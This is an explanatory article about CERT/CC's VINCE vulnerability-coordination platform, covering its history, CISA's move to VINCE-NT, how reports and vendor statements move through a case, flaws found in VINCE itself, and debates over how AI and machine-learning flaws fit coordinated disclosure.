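# VINCE, CERT/CC's vulnerability coordination platform, and its use in AI cases

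## What VINCE is and who runs it

The Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) is a web platform where people who find security flaws in software work with the companies that have to fix them, before the public learns of the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, built VINCE and began using it in March 2020. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsored the platform and handled its own cases there until it launched a successor, VINCE-NT, in September 2026. CERT/CC still runs the original. Reports about AI systems go through the same platform as reports about other software. In November 2023, the SEI announced a team for AI reports, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).

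### Vulnerabilities and coordinated disclosure

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a condition or behavior that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition covers coding errors, poor configuration choices and design decisions. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed schedule. The public is told later because a warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until the flaw is fixed. According to the guide, participants keep asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

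The reporter is the person who reports the flaw, often the one who found it. The vendor is whoever makes the affected product, whether a company or a volunteer who maintains free software. A coordinator is a third party who brings the two together, which helps when a vendor does not answer or when one flaw affects several vendors' products (a multiparty case).

A case usually produces two public records, a CVE ID and a vulnerability note. A CVE ID is a number assigned to a known vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Some vendors can assign these numbers, and CERT/CC prefers that they do so for flaws in their own products, according to *For Reporters*, its help page for VINCE users. A vulnerability note is CERT/CC's public advisory on a case and includes each vendor's status and statement. CERT/CC can publish one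 without the vendor's cooperation.

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021), a study of CERT/CC's email records, notes that the center is separate from US-CERT, a part of the Department of Homeland Security whose functions passed to CISA in 2018. CERT/CC takes cases from any country, though it works mainly in English and most of its funding is American.

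CERT/CC coordinates only a small share of the vulnerabilities that become public. Until 2006 it tried to document every known vulnerability. After that it opened cases only for flaws that people reported to it directly or that particularly interested its staff. Sridhar and colleagues found that it coordinated 5.8 percent of the vulnerabilities that entered the US National Vulnerability Database in 2012 and 0.2 percent of those in 2019. Part of this fall came from the database's rapid growth, but the number of vulnerabilities CERT/CC coordinated also fell, from roughly 300 to 35, based on the study's yearly totals. The 2019 figures may be somewhat low because CERT/CC's staff were still matching recent cases to their CVE IDs. The cases it does take lean toward those that are hard to coordinate.

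### From encrypted email to a shared discussion

For its first few decades, CERT/CC coordinated by email. It could not copy all the vendors on one message because many of them wanted to keep what they said about their products private. Its staff therefore wrote tools that generated a separate encrypted message for each vendor, according to CERT/CC's *Contact Management*, a page of the online edition of the disclosure guide. The messages were encrypted with PGP, in which every correspondent has their own key, so the staff had to keep an up-to-date key as well as an address for each vendor.

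In this hub-and-spoke arrangement, CERT/CC communicated with each party separately, so a leak in one conversation did not expose the others. But CERT/CC had to relay every message and keep track of who knew what.

Suppose a reporter finds a flaw that affects ten vendors, and one of these eleven parties asks a question that the other ten answer. If CERT/CC relays each message separately, each one takes eleven emails, because the sender writes one to CERT/CC and CERT/CC writes ten to the other parties. The eleven messages would take 121 emails, compared with eleven posts in a shared discussion. With twenty vendors, the same exchange would take 441 emails or 21 posts. These hypothetical totals leave out the short notices that VINCE emails to users when something new appears.

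Letting the parties write to each other directly would not have solved the problem, because each pair would have needed its own secure line. CERT/CC's *Communication Topology*, another page of the guide, gives the number of pairs among N participants as (N² − N)/2, so five participants make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

The old method of coordinating by email came under strain in the largest cases. Sridhar and colleagues, who had access to the metadata of 434,000 emails but not their contents, grouped them into about 46,700 cases. Three quarters of the cases involved seven or fewer email addresses, which one analyst with a mail program could presumably handle. The largest involved 1,222 addresses, and a 2014 case over faulty implementations of the TLS encryption protocol generated more than 27,000 emails.

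They also estimated that in the first year of a case, each additional affected vendor was associated with about 20 percent more email, after adjusting for the number of recipients and other differences between cases. The estimate falls to about 2 percent in a simpler version of their model, which averages over a vulnerability's whole life instead of treating the first year separately. The extra work came early, while the parties were still arranging a fix. CERT/CC was also choosing more of these cases, and by 2019 each additional vendor raised the odds of CERT/CC taking on a vulnerability by about a quarter.

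CERT/CC's staff had already reached the same view from experience. In a June 2018 talk, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Laurie Tyzenhaus, who led the center's disclosure team, told an audience of security teams that hub and spoke "does not scale" (Tyzenhaus, 2018). Tyzenhaus listed everyday problems: working out whom to notify, finding out later whom they had missed, and reconciling vendors' conflicting disclosure policies. Much of the effort came after publication, because vendors had to contact CERT/CC to update their part of a note. Tyzenhaus also cited Microsoft's letter to Congress about Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public in January 2018. Microsoft had argued that a case that complex could require direct contact among the affected companies.

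The solution in the slides was a private shared space with file storage and threaded discussion, where vendors who joined late could read the history at once. Since the early 2000s, CERT/CC had improvised something similar for its largest cases, using conference calls, group meetings and private mailing lists. With VINCE, CERT/CC does this by default, opening a private message board for each new case and inviting the reporter and the affected vendors. In the user FAQ, CERT/CC calls this a "bus topology", after computer networks in which all machines share a single line.

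VINCE is less private than the method it replaced. Everyone in a case can read every post in its discussion, including posts from before they joined, and the participants may well include competing vendors. Users can send private messages to CERT/CC but not to one another. Security now depends on access controls and an encrypted web connection, so it is very important that CERT/CC admits the right people.

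CERT/CC acknowledges other weaknesses. Direct contact among the parties is faster, but it sometimes makes agreement harder. Some vendors never join the discussion, and the coordinator presumably still has to pursue them one by one. VINCE is also a single point of failure. CERT/CC writes in its page on topology that it loses the ability to coordinate effectively if the platform goes down. Partly for that reason, the staff have begun a research project, the Vultron Protocol, which would let organizations exchange case information between their own systems instead of sharing one platform.

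### The launch in 2020

CERT/CC introduced VINCE gradually. For the first six months it moved new reports onto the platform slowly and invited vendors case by case. Then, on September 16, 2020, it sent out CERT/CC's *VINCE* (2020), a letter over the name of Art Manion, one of its analysts. The copy that reached the maintainers of GNU Wget, a free download tool, survives in a public mailing-list archive. (Sridhar and colleagues date the start of the transition to June 2020, but the letter is the center's own announcement and gives March.)

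Manion announced that VINCE was becoming the primary channel for receiving reports, notifying vendors, discussing cases, collecting vendors' statements and publishing notes. He said CERT/CC was "intentionally stepping back from the role of central communications hub". Vendors should expect less and less email, and the notices they received would contain no case details.

Manion wrote in the letter that change has costs and that "we are asking you to share these costs". He did not list them, but the instructions that follow show several. Each person at a vendor had to create an account. CERT/CC then had to verify that the person worked for that vendor, using its existing contacts, PGP keys and other evidence, and this could take time. Somebody at the vendor had to manage the group of users. A company that dealt with several coordinators would also have one more website to watch, and Manion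 conceded that a different platform for every coordinator "will not scale well". He proposed a programming interface through which a vendor's own software could exchange data with VINCE, and eventually a common standard for all such platforms.

CERT/CC expected VINCE to reduce the effort per case and widen coverage. It set no deadline for moving to VINCE and continued to support PGP email at a lower level of service, but vendors need an account to view the reports in VINCE or take part in the discussion. CERT/CC later published the platform's code.

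Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the investment was worthwhile. On its contact management page, CERT/CC says VINCE lets it handle more cases with many more vendors, but it gives no figures. The email study cannot settle the question either, because its data predate the move.

### CISA's cases and VINCE-NT

CERT/CC and CISA each used VINCE for their own cases. CERT/CC coordinated its cases and published vulnerability notes about them. CISA sponsored and paid for the platform, and Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory, did part of the work on CISA's cases. Kendall Bean described the laboratory's role in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026), the slides for a talk on May 12, 2026. Bean's analysts put reporters and vendors in touch, asked vendors to confirm the findings, negotiated the timing and published the resulting advisories on CISA's website. Bean called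 VINCE "CISA's dedicated vulnerability coordination platform", while CERT/CC's user FAQ names CERT/CC as the only coordinator that the platform supports. A reporter could easily have used VINCE without knowing which organization was handling the case.

The two caseloads began to separate on September 17, 2026, when CISA launched VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), which it hosts and manages itself. According to the notice at the top of CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who reports a vulnerability to CISA or expects CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT after November 17, 2026.

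Two trade publications covered CISA's FAQ on existing cases the day after the launch. According to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026), active cases would move over the following weeks, and a case coordinator would contact the people involved with a date. Inactive cases stay on the old platform. Taken literally, "active VINCE cases" would include CERT/CC's own, but the phrase probably covers only CISA's, since the notice on the reporting form mentions only CISA's casework.

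The accounts also differ on what becomes of the old platform. French (2026) wrote in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, on the security news site SC Media, that VINCE-NT "will replace the original VINCE". According to CERT/CC's reporting form, however, users may continue to contact the SEI and "use the legacy VINCE portal". Both statements are true if VINCE-NT replaces VINCE only for CISA's cases. "Legacy" suggests that the old system is being phased out, but the word may be CISA's, since the notice on the form directs questions to "us" at a CISA address. The portal is better evidence of CERT/CC's position. On its front page, *VINCE*, vendors can sign in and anyone can report a vulnerability, with or without an account. The reporting form was still online at the end of November, almost two weeks after CISA's cutoff, though its heading for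 VINCE-NT still read "Launching Soon".

People who use both platforms will have to learn two sets of terms. On VINCE-NT, a vendor, developer or maintainer is a "supplier", a product is a "component", and a researcher or finder is a "reporter". French reports that the data showing whether a product is affected will also change, to more closely follow the CVE record format and the Common Security Advisory Framework, a standard for machine-readable advisories. CISA calls this "more specific and formal" than the vendor information in VINCE's notes. Companies that track advisories automatically should find the new data easier to process, but they will still need to read CERT/CC's notes in the older form.

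CISA's other claims for VINCE-NT are harder to assess. The agency promises a simpler reporting form, better sorting of urgent cases, more automation in publishing advisories, and stronger support for cases with many parties. It also says the platform will work better with its internal tools, which is plausible now that the agency manages it directly. CISA had not answered French's request for details of the security improvements and the automation by the time the article appeared. It did clarify that VINCE-NT is separate from its Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Platform, which takes in reports about the systems of federal civilian agencies.

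The move coincided with the departure of CISA's vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik. On October 23, between the launch and the November cutoff, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik planned to start a new job in November.

The split leaves CERT/CC's finances unclear. Poireault reports that the change shifts "ownership, sponsorship and management of the platform" to CISA's disclosure team. That description fits VINCE-NT but does not establish who pays for the original VINCE. The old portal and its reporting form both carry the footer "Sponsored by CISA", which may be out of date. The notice to users does not mention funding or how many of VINCE's cases CISA is taking with it.

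## How a report moves through VINCE

### Filing a report

CERT/CC usually recommends that people who find a flaw contact the vendor first. In its guidance on requesting assistance, CERT/CC also advises them to check whether a non-disclosure agreement covers what they found. Those who still want CERT/CC's help fill in a web form.

The reporter gives the product's name and version and describes the flaw, preferably with a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works). CERT/CC's form has separate boxes for the access an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and how the reporter found the flaw. The reporter can attach one file of up to 10 MB and describe several flaws together if they affect the same product. The sample report in CERT/CC's *VINCE API*, a guide for programmers, also has fields for whether the flaw is already public and whether attackers are exploiting it.

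Reporters may use a pseudonym. Unless they object, CERT/CC gives their contact details to the vendors and credits them in anything it publishes. Reporters can also include private comments, which CERT/CC does not pass on.

VINCE then emails the reporter a VRF (Vulnerability Reporting Form) number and marks the report "pending". According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, part of the user manual, coordinators who have questions at this stage post them as comments on the report. The reporter gets an email about the update but has to log in to read it. Reporters can edit the report only while it is pending, but they can add comments after that.

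CERT/CC typically responds to requests within 24 to 48 hours. In its general FAQ, it tells users to expect a response within three days, which is the closest it comes to a service guarantee. Neither figure covers the decision on whether to take the case, which has no time limit.

### Which cases CERT/CC takes

In deciding whether to coordinate a case, CERT/CC considers whether:

- the vendor has not replied in a reasonable time or has stopped communicating, typically for about two weeks
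- the vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly documenting the fix
- the flaw affects several vendors, which would be hard for one reporter to coordinate
- the flaw could cause nationwide or worldwide damage, as a problem in the internet's basic protocols might
- a third party could help the reporter and the vendor communicate
- the reporter wants to remain anonymous

Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee help. CERT/CC may decline a report that lacks strong evidence, and it generally declines requests from people who only want a CVE ID or only want it to publish something. It also turns away good reports when its staff lack the time.

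CERT/CC's guidance, which may be out of date, says that it also scores every new report under version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of severity, and generally declines those with low "environmental" scores. Environmental scores take account of how widely people use the software, so CERT/CC often declines reports about obscure products. But CERT/CC stopped providing CVSS scores in its vulnerability notes when it released VINCE, because it had concluded that CVSS had serious shortcomings. It may still use the scores internally.

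If CERT/CC accepts the report, it assigns a VU number and the status changes to "open". "Published" means that CERT/CC has issued a vulnerability note. "Closed" can mean either that CERT/CC declined the report or that it finished the case. A reporter can ask CERT/CC to reconsider by commenting on the closed report, for example with new technical details or news that the vendor has stopped cooperating.

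If CERT/CC declines a report, the reporter can contact the vendor again and, if that fails, publish the flaw. CERT/CC asks reporters who publish to include enough detail for users to protect themselves, but not a full proof of concept.

### Bringing in the vendors

CERT/CC forwards an accepted report to the affected vendors as soon as practical. Each vendor gets an email notice and logs in to VINCE to read the report. CERT/CC neither signs nor encrypts these notices, as it warned vendors in its launch letter (CERT/CC, 2020).

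CERT/CC asks each vendor whether the flaw is real, whether a recent or upcoming release deals with it, and, if not, when a fix might be ready. A vendor that hears about a case from a participant can ask CERT/CC for access to it.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may tell parties other than the affected vendors about a flaw before publication. These include vendors whose products are not vulnerable, outside experts, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. CERT/CC limits this to parties it trusts who can contribute to the solution.

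A vendor can also start a case. If it finds a flaw in a shared component, such as an open-source library, CERT/CC can coordinate with the other vendors and keep the reporting vendor anonymous. But vendors cannot add one another to a case. In October 2020 a user asked for a way to invite other vendors, and the request was still open in a 2024 copy of CERT/CC's *Issues*, the public list of bugs and suggestions for the software.

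### Accounts and vendor groups

VINCE accounts belong to individuals, whom CERT/CC then links to a vendor's group. According to CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, VINCE automatically links people whom CERT/CC already trusts, for instance because it has verified their email address. For anyone else, CERT/CC uses what it calls "a two-person validation process". It does not explain the steps, but presumably two of its staff must approve the person.

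The first user in a group becomes its administrator and can invite colleagues or appoint more administrators. By default, everyone in the group can see all the vendor's cases. A large company may not want that, so administrators can switch the default off and grant access case by case. Their colleagues then can't see a new case until an administrator gives them access.

CERT/CC relies on administrators to remove people who leave. If email to a user permanently bounces, CERT/CC also disables the account immediately and removes the user from every group. This would miss a former employee whose old address still accepts mail.

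Reporters can take part under a display name, and CERT/CC suggests that those who want anonymity also use a temporary email address. CERT/CC shares the contact details on the reporting form by default, so entering real ones can reveal a reporter's identity.

People can report a flaw without an account, but then they cannot talk to the vendors or follow the case. They can gain access later by creating an account with the email address they gave on the form. Someone who lost access to a throwaway address would presumably have to ask CERT/CC for help.

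### The shared discussion

Each case has a discussion page, with a post from the coordinators pinned at the top and a list of participants at the side. Participants can upload files there, and vendors can add their own tracking numbers.

| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Original report | CERT/CC, the reporter (with an account) and everyone in the case |
| Private comments on the reporting form | CERT/CC, but not vendors |
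| Posts in the case discussion | Everyone in the case, including those who join later |
| Private message from a user to CERT/CC | That user and CERT/CC's analysts |
| Private message from CERT/CC to a vendor | CERT/CC's analysts and everyone in the vendor's group |
| Vendor's status and statement before publication | The vendor and the coordinators, unless the vendor shares them with the case |
| Draft vulnerability note | Usually everyone in the case |

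A vendor's employee can send CERT/CC a private message that colleagues do not see. According to CERT/CC, however, all members of the vendor's group can read the messages it sends to the vendor, so a reply about a delicate matter may reach the employee's colleagues.

### What vendors say about their products

Once CERT/CC has listed the vulnerabilities in a case, it asks each vendor for a status on each one: Affected, Not Affected or Unknown. The vendor can add a statement and links. The coordinators must approve these and any later changes, even after publication.

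CERT/CC applies "Affected" even to products that the vendor has already fixed, no longer supports or does not intend to fix, because customers may still be running vulnerable versions. "Not Affected" is for products that never had the flaw. If a vendor recommends any action, even that customers review the impact, CERT/CC considers "Not Affected" very difficult to justify.

"Unknown" is harder to interpret because the label alone does not show why it applies. A vendor can choose it while still investigating, or because its own policy defines the terms differently. It is also the default, and CERT/CC explains that in a published note it may mean that the vendor has not replied, that CERT/CC has not processed the reply, or that CERT/CC never contacted the vendor, perhaps because it could not find anyone to write to.

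CERT/CC accepts a vendor's word that its products are not affected unless it has strong evidence to the contrary. It reproduces vendors' statements verbatim, even when it disagrees with them, and can add a comment in an addendum. It also uses addenda to supply missing information. CERT/CC's documentation shows an example from its 2020 case on networking software made by Treck. The firewall maker SonicWall had not provided a statement for the record, so CERT/CC added that SonicWall had said its operating system did not use Treck's software.

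### The 45-day deadline

By default, CERT/CC discloses a vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It calls this "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a fix, because researchers who do not expect disclosure may publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

CERT/CC is inconsistent about when the 45 days begin. In its policy, it counts from the initial report, but in its advice to vendors, it counts from its first attempt to contact them. If CERT/CC took ten days to accept a report, the second method would give the vendor ten more days. The policy is presumably more authoritative, although the parties can negotiate another date.

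Under the policy, CERT/CC is likely to publish sooner than scheduled if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the threat is especially serious. It allows more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. An especially trivial flaw may also justify a different date. CERT/CC makes the final choice based on what it considers best for the community overall, and it may decide not to publish at all.

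By submitting a report, the reporter accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over coordination and over what appears on its site. But CERT/CC also regards the reporter as the owner of the information, free to disclose it at any time, so the reporter can end the embargo early.

### Publication

The case page shows an expected publication date. CERT/CC typically shares a draft of the vulnerability note one to two weeks before that date, and participants can comment on it in the discussion or privately. The note describes the flaw, its impact and any solution, and includes the vendors' statuses and statements.

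If the vendor cannot or will not assign a CVE ID, CERT/CC does so before publication. On the agreed date, CERT/CC may publish its note, and the vendor and reporter typically publish their own advisories. Whoever assigned the CVE ID creates the public CVE record, and the National Vulnerability Database then adds an entry.

### When someone does not respond

CERT/CC tries to bring in vendors that have no account or do not answer, but continues without them if that fails. CERT/CC says it tries to warn "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the unresponsive vendor's software, then sends the unresponsive vendor a reminder and publishes the note. This keeps one company from blocking disclosure, but the public may learn of the flaw before there is a fix.

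Reporters may also stop responding. Some never create an account, and CERT/CC may have no way to contact them. If an unresponsive reporter is listed among the participants, CERT/CC may write to them directly. Otherwise the vendor has to work from the original report, which is a problem if the vendor cannot reproduce the flaw.

Bean writes that Idaho National Laboratory, in the cases it handled for CISA, could use a verification laboratory to check a patch or workaround when the vendor or researcher was unresponsive. The verification laboratory could also recommend protective measures if the vendor offered none. CERT/CC checks reports before accepting them, but its published procedure does not mention a comparable laboratory.

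Even active participants can miss updates to a case. In May 2021 a user complained that new ones were not easy to spot, and that complaint was also still open in the 2024 copy of CERT/CC's list.

### The software

VINCE is written in Python with Django, a common framework for building websites. It has three applications, each with its own database. Coordinators work in VINCETRACK, which has access to all three databases. Vendors and reporters use VINCECOMM, and VINCEPUB provides the public notes. VINCECOMM and VINCEPUB can each access only their own data, which should limit the damage if someone breaks into the public site.

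CERT/CC designed VINCE to run on Amazon's cloud services, which handle tasks such as logins, file storage and email. Another organization could replace these with its own services, or run a development version on LocalStack, which imitates Amazon's services on a local machine. It might have to change some of the code that handles files.

VINCE now has a programming interface (API) of the kind Manion proposed in 2020. With a key from their profile page, users can retrieve their cases, including the posts, original report and draft note, and submit a vendor's status and statement. CERT/CC doesn't document a way to post in a discussion through the API. In June 2024 an SEI staff member asked for a field showing when a case had last changed. Without one, a vendor's program presumably has to keep checking the contents of each case for changes.

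A separate public API provides the published notes without a login and also offers them as machine-readable advisories in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) format. CERT/CC cautions that these advisories mainly identify vendors rather than specific products and support only two statuses, affected and not affected. Its sample advisory, about a flaw in a small web server called muhttpd, lists AT&T as not affected and the Canadian telecom company SaskTel with no status. A company that uses these advisories to track its exposure would still need to read the notes.

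### The open-source release

CERT/CC created VINCE's public code repository on March 2, 2020, according to RepositoryStats' *CERTCC / VINCE*. The date the code appeared there is less clear, but CERT/CC had probably published some by October 2022. A vulnerability record from that month covers version 1.48.0, the earliest release listed in releasealert.dev's *CERTCC/VINCE*, which gives no date for it. Users were posting suggestions in the repository by October 2020, but they could have done so without seeing any code.

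VINCE's license is permissive and lets anyone use, modify or sell the software without paying a fee. ScanCode LicenseDB's *MIT (SEI)* reproduces the terms. CERT/CC also provided some settings for other users to change the organization's name and the labels on report and case numbers.

No public evidence shows that another organization runs its own copy of VINCE. RepositoryStats counted 25 forks (copies of the code) in December 2024, but people often make these just to study or change the code. Idaho National Laboratory's analysts worked in VINCE on CISA's behalf, but this does not show that the laboratory hosted its own copy.

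### Vulnerabilities in VINCE itself

VINCE holds details of flaws that vendors have not yet fixed, so a flaw in the platform could expose many other products. CERT/CC and outside researchers have found several flaws in VINCE, and CERT/CC has assigned them CVE IDs, as any other vendor would.

Four flaws in VINCE became public in 2022. Nick Sanzotta, a researcher at the security company Rapid7, reported two that let a logged-in attacker insert HTML, the code used to build web pages. One was in an email's subject line (CVE Program, *CVE-2022-40257*, 2022) and the other was in the "Product Affected" field of a form (GCVE, *CVE-2022-40248*, 2022). CERT/CC fixed both in version 1.50.4. A third flaw let an attacker craft a link that sent a logged-in user to a malicious site imitating VINCE, where the user might give away a password (*CVE-2022-25799*).

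The fourth vulnerability was the most serious, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. releasealert.dev's *CVE-2022-40238* explains that a logged-in attacker could plant a malicious Python object in a user's profile, and the server could run the attacker's code when someone opened that profile. Anyone can create a VINCE account, so the login requirement would not have been much of an obstacle. Version 1.50.5 fixed the vulnerability.

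An independent index, *CERT/CC*, lists two more vulnerabilities in VINCE from October 2024. One could have let an attacker disrupt the service, and the other let logged-in users open the user management page without permission.

Guillem Lefait reported the latest flaw in VINCE, which became public on May 7, 2026. According to the official record, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-8142* (2026) reproduces, VINCE did not properly verify the sender's address on incoming email but relied on it for automated actions such as creating or updating tickets, the coordinators' work records. An outsider without an account could therefore have posed as someone else. CISA rated the flaw 6.5 (medium) and on May 8 recorded no known exploitation.

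The flaw affected version 3.0.38 and earlier. CERT/CC was running 3.0.39 by the time it last updated the record in June, but the newest tagged release on releasealert.dev's list that month was 3.0.36. Anyone running their own copy would still have had the flaw unless they had taken newer code directly from the repository.

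## How reports about AI are received and judged

A flaw in an AI system is different from a flaw that AI finds in other software. If someone gets a company's chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the flaw is in the AI system. If an AI model finds a coding error in a web browser, CERT/CC can treat it like any other browser flaw.

AI is greatly increasing the number of reports about ordinary software. Participants in a CVE Program (2026) forum on July 30 described more work at every stage, from checking reports to assigning CVE IDs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the US government launched Gold Eagle on July 14 as a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use AI to find, confirm and fix vulnerabilities. Gold Eagle works within CISA's VINCE platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, although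 CISA now handles its own cases on VINCE-NT. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

### The AI Security Incident Response Team

The SEI created AISIRT because its researchers were seeing more attacks on AI systems and more attacks that used AI, according to Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, and Gregory Touhill. They spoke at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, and Infosecurity Magazine covered their talk in *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. AISIRT began partial operations in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, a month before the public announcement.

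In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, SEI director Paul Nielsen argued that the AI field needed a coordination center. The team would also support the security response work that a presidential executive order on AI had called for.

The announcement covers all sorts of AI systems, including "commerce and lifestyle platforms", but gives most weight to critical infrastructure and defense. McIlvenny and Touhill described a narrower focus on systems that defense and national security organizations use or care about. Anyone can report a flaw in a consumer chatbot, but the report may not be a priority.

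AISIRT has no reporting form, so the SEI directs people who find AI flaws to CERT/CC's. The university has not published details of how the two teams divide the work. CERT/CC appears to supply the platform, the vendor contacts, the CVE IDs and the vulnerability notes, while AISIRT supplies people who understand machine learning. AISIRT also does research, including on tools for discovering AI vulnerabilities. Its members include AI specialists, network engineers and threat intelligence researchers, and it can call on others at the university.

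The team's workload is hard to judge. The announcement came before most of the team's work, and neither the account of the RSA talk nor the university's later article on FLARE-AI, a reporting system that connects to VINCE, gives the number of AI reports.

### When an AI flaw is a vulnerability

Under CERT/CC's definition, an AI flaw is a vulnerability if it lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. For most software, people can guess the policy, such as that strangers should not be able to read your email. The policy is less obvious for a machine-learning model, which its developers expect to be wrong some of the time.

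*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) is a thought experiment by four SEI researchers about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE IDs. These IDs matter because the US National Vulnerability Database requires one for every entry. When federal rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in that database.

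A coding error in TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, can get a CVE ID like an error in any other program. Weaknesses in the learning method itself were harder to handle. CERT/CC had published a note, without a CVE ID, about classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard way of training neural networks. An attacker can craft inputs that make such a classifier give the wrong answer.

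Spring and colleagues checked this flaw against the CVE rules of the time. An issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, but gradient descent has no owner. An issue should also count if it violated the product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate might serve as the policy, since an attacker could exceed that rate by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. An issue could also count if it had a negative impact, which seemed likely in at least some systems.

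The rules also determined how many CVE IDs to assign. If there was no secure way to use a method, one ID covered every product that used it. The precedent was MD5, a cryptographic algorithm whose weakness has its own CVE ID. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that, under the rules, the flaw should get a single CVE ID.

Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts were still uncomfortable with that answer. They thought the flaw might belong in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of general types of mistakes. In that case it would not get a CVE ID, because CVE IDs do not go to categories of vulnerabilities, according to the slides for a talk about *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021). Not every model is equally exposed to inputs from attackers, and it was unclear who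 would be responsible for a fix. Many organizations also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, but the only known remedy was to add layers of protection around the model.

The group made no final recommendation. They tried to score the flaw under CVSS and got the maximum, 10 out of 10, even after assuming no loss of confidentiality. CVSS scores are based on a reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be used in almost anything, including a car, where the flaw could cause a crash. They suspected the problem was with CVSS rather than the flaw.

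They then considered giving CVE IDs to trained models, which are more clearly products and have versions. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid the wearer from two person-detection models. A CVE ID for a specific model could come with specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. Apple may already have set a precedent with CVE-2019-8760, which identifies a Face ID flaw that the company fixed by improving its machine-learning models.

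Assigning CVE IDs to vulnerable machine-learning models would have left every such system with an open ID, because in 2020 every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses. Researchers might see an open ID as a mark against their work and stop sharing models. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred such IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. That estimate is probably too low now that developers release so many more models.

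Neither option would have made coordination much easier. No list showed which products used which algorithms or models, so a coordinator would not have known whom to invite. Machine-learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone. CERT/CC's 45-day embargo is less useful when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, although vendors could use the time to add protections.

### The case for a separate process

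Spring and colleagues limited their thought experiment to security and left out problems such as unfairness. But people also want to report biased or dangerous output, even when no attacker is involved.

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a separate process for this wider set of problems, which they deliberately call "flaws". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which cites their work, defines a flaw in almost the same words that CERT/CC uses for a vulnerability, except that the policy a flaw violates can concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants would have a flaw under this definition, but probably not a vulnerability under CERT/CC's.

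Cattell and colleagues' process starts with an extended model card, a document in which the developer states what the model is for and what is in scope. It also includes automated verification of reports and an independent panel to settle disputes. The panel is the biggest difference from VINCE, where no outside body rules on whether a vendor is right to reject a report.

There are good reasons to want different evidence for AI flaws. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries can't be classed simply as broken or working, so a single demonstration may not prove much. Longpre and colleagues add that most consumer models run on the developer's servers, so users may not know which version they are using, and a flaw may be impossible to reproduce after the developer changes the model.

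The organizers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, tried a version of the process. Participants received detailed model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre and colleagues conclude from the pilot that structured outside evaluation is feasible at scale, but their assessment is not independent, because Ghosh is an author of both papers. An organized event is also easier than ordinary casework, in which the vendor may not have published a model card and may not respond to reports.

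The SEI prefers to adapt the existing process. At the RSA Conference, McIlvenny and Touhill listed eight lessons from AISIRT's first six months:

- AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities.
- They occur throughout the whole system, not just in the model.
- Cybersecurity processes are mature and should continue to evolve to support AI.
- AI systems differ from traditional IT in several ways.
- Their complexity makes it harder to sort reports and diagnose problems.
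- Tools for identifying AI vulnerabilities are not yet good enough.
- AI developers need training in secure development that suits their work.
- Testers who attack a system during development can find serious weaknesses early.

The first three support the SEI's position most directly. If the flaw is in the software around a model, CERT/CC already knows how to find the vendors, negotiate a disclosure date and publish a note. A separate process would have to rebuild much of this, and might widen the "growing disconnect" between AI security and established disclosure that *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) describes.

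But the next three lessons give Cattell and colleagues some support, because they concern how AI cases are harder to judge. McIlvenny also expected at least 20 percent of AISIRT's structure to change. The SEI has since published a longer account of its experience, the August 2024 paper *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an extension of coordinated disclosure to AI.

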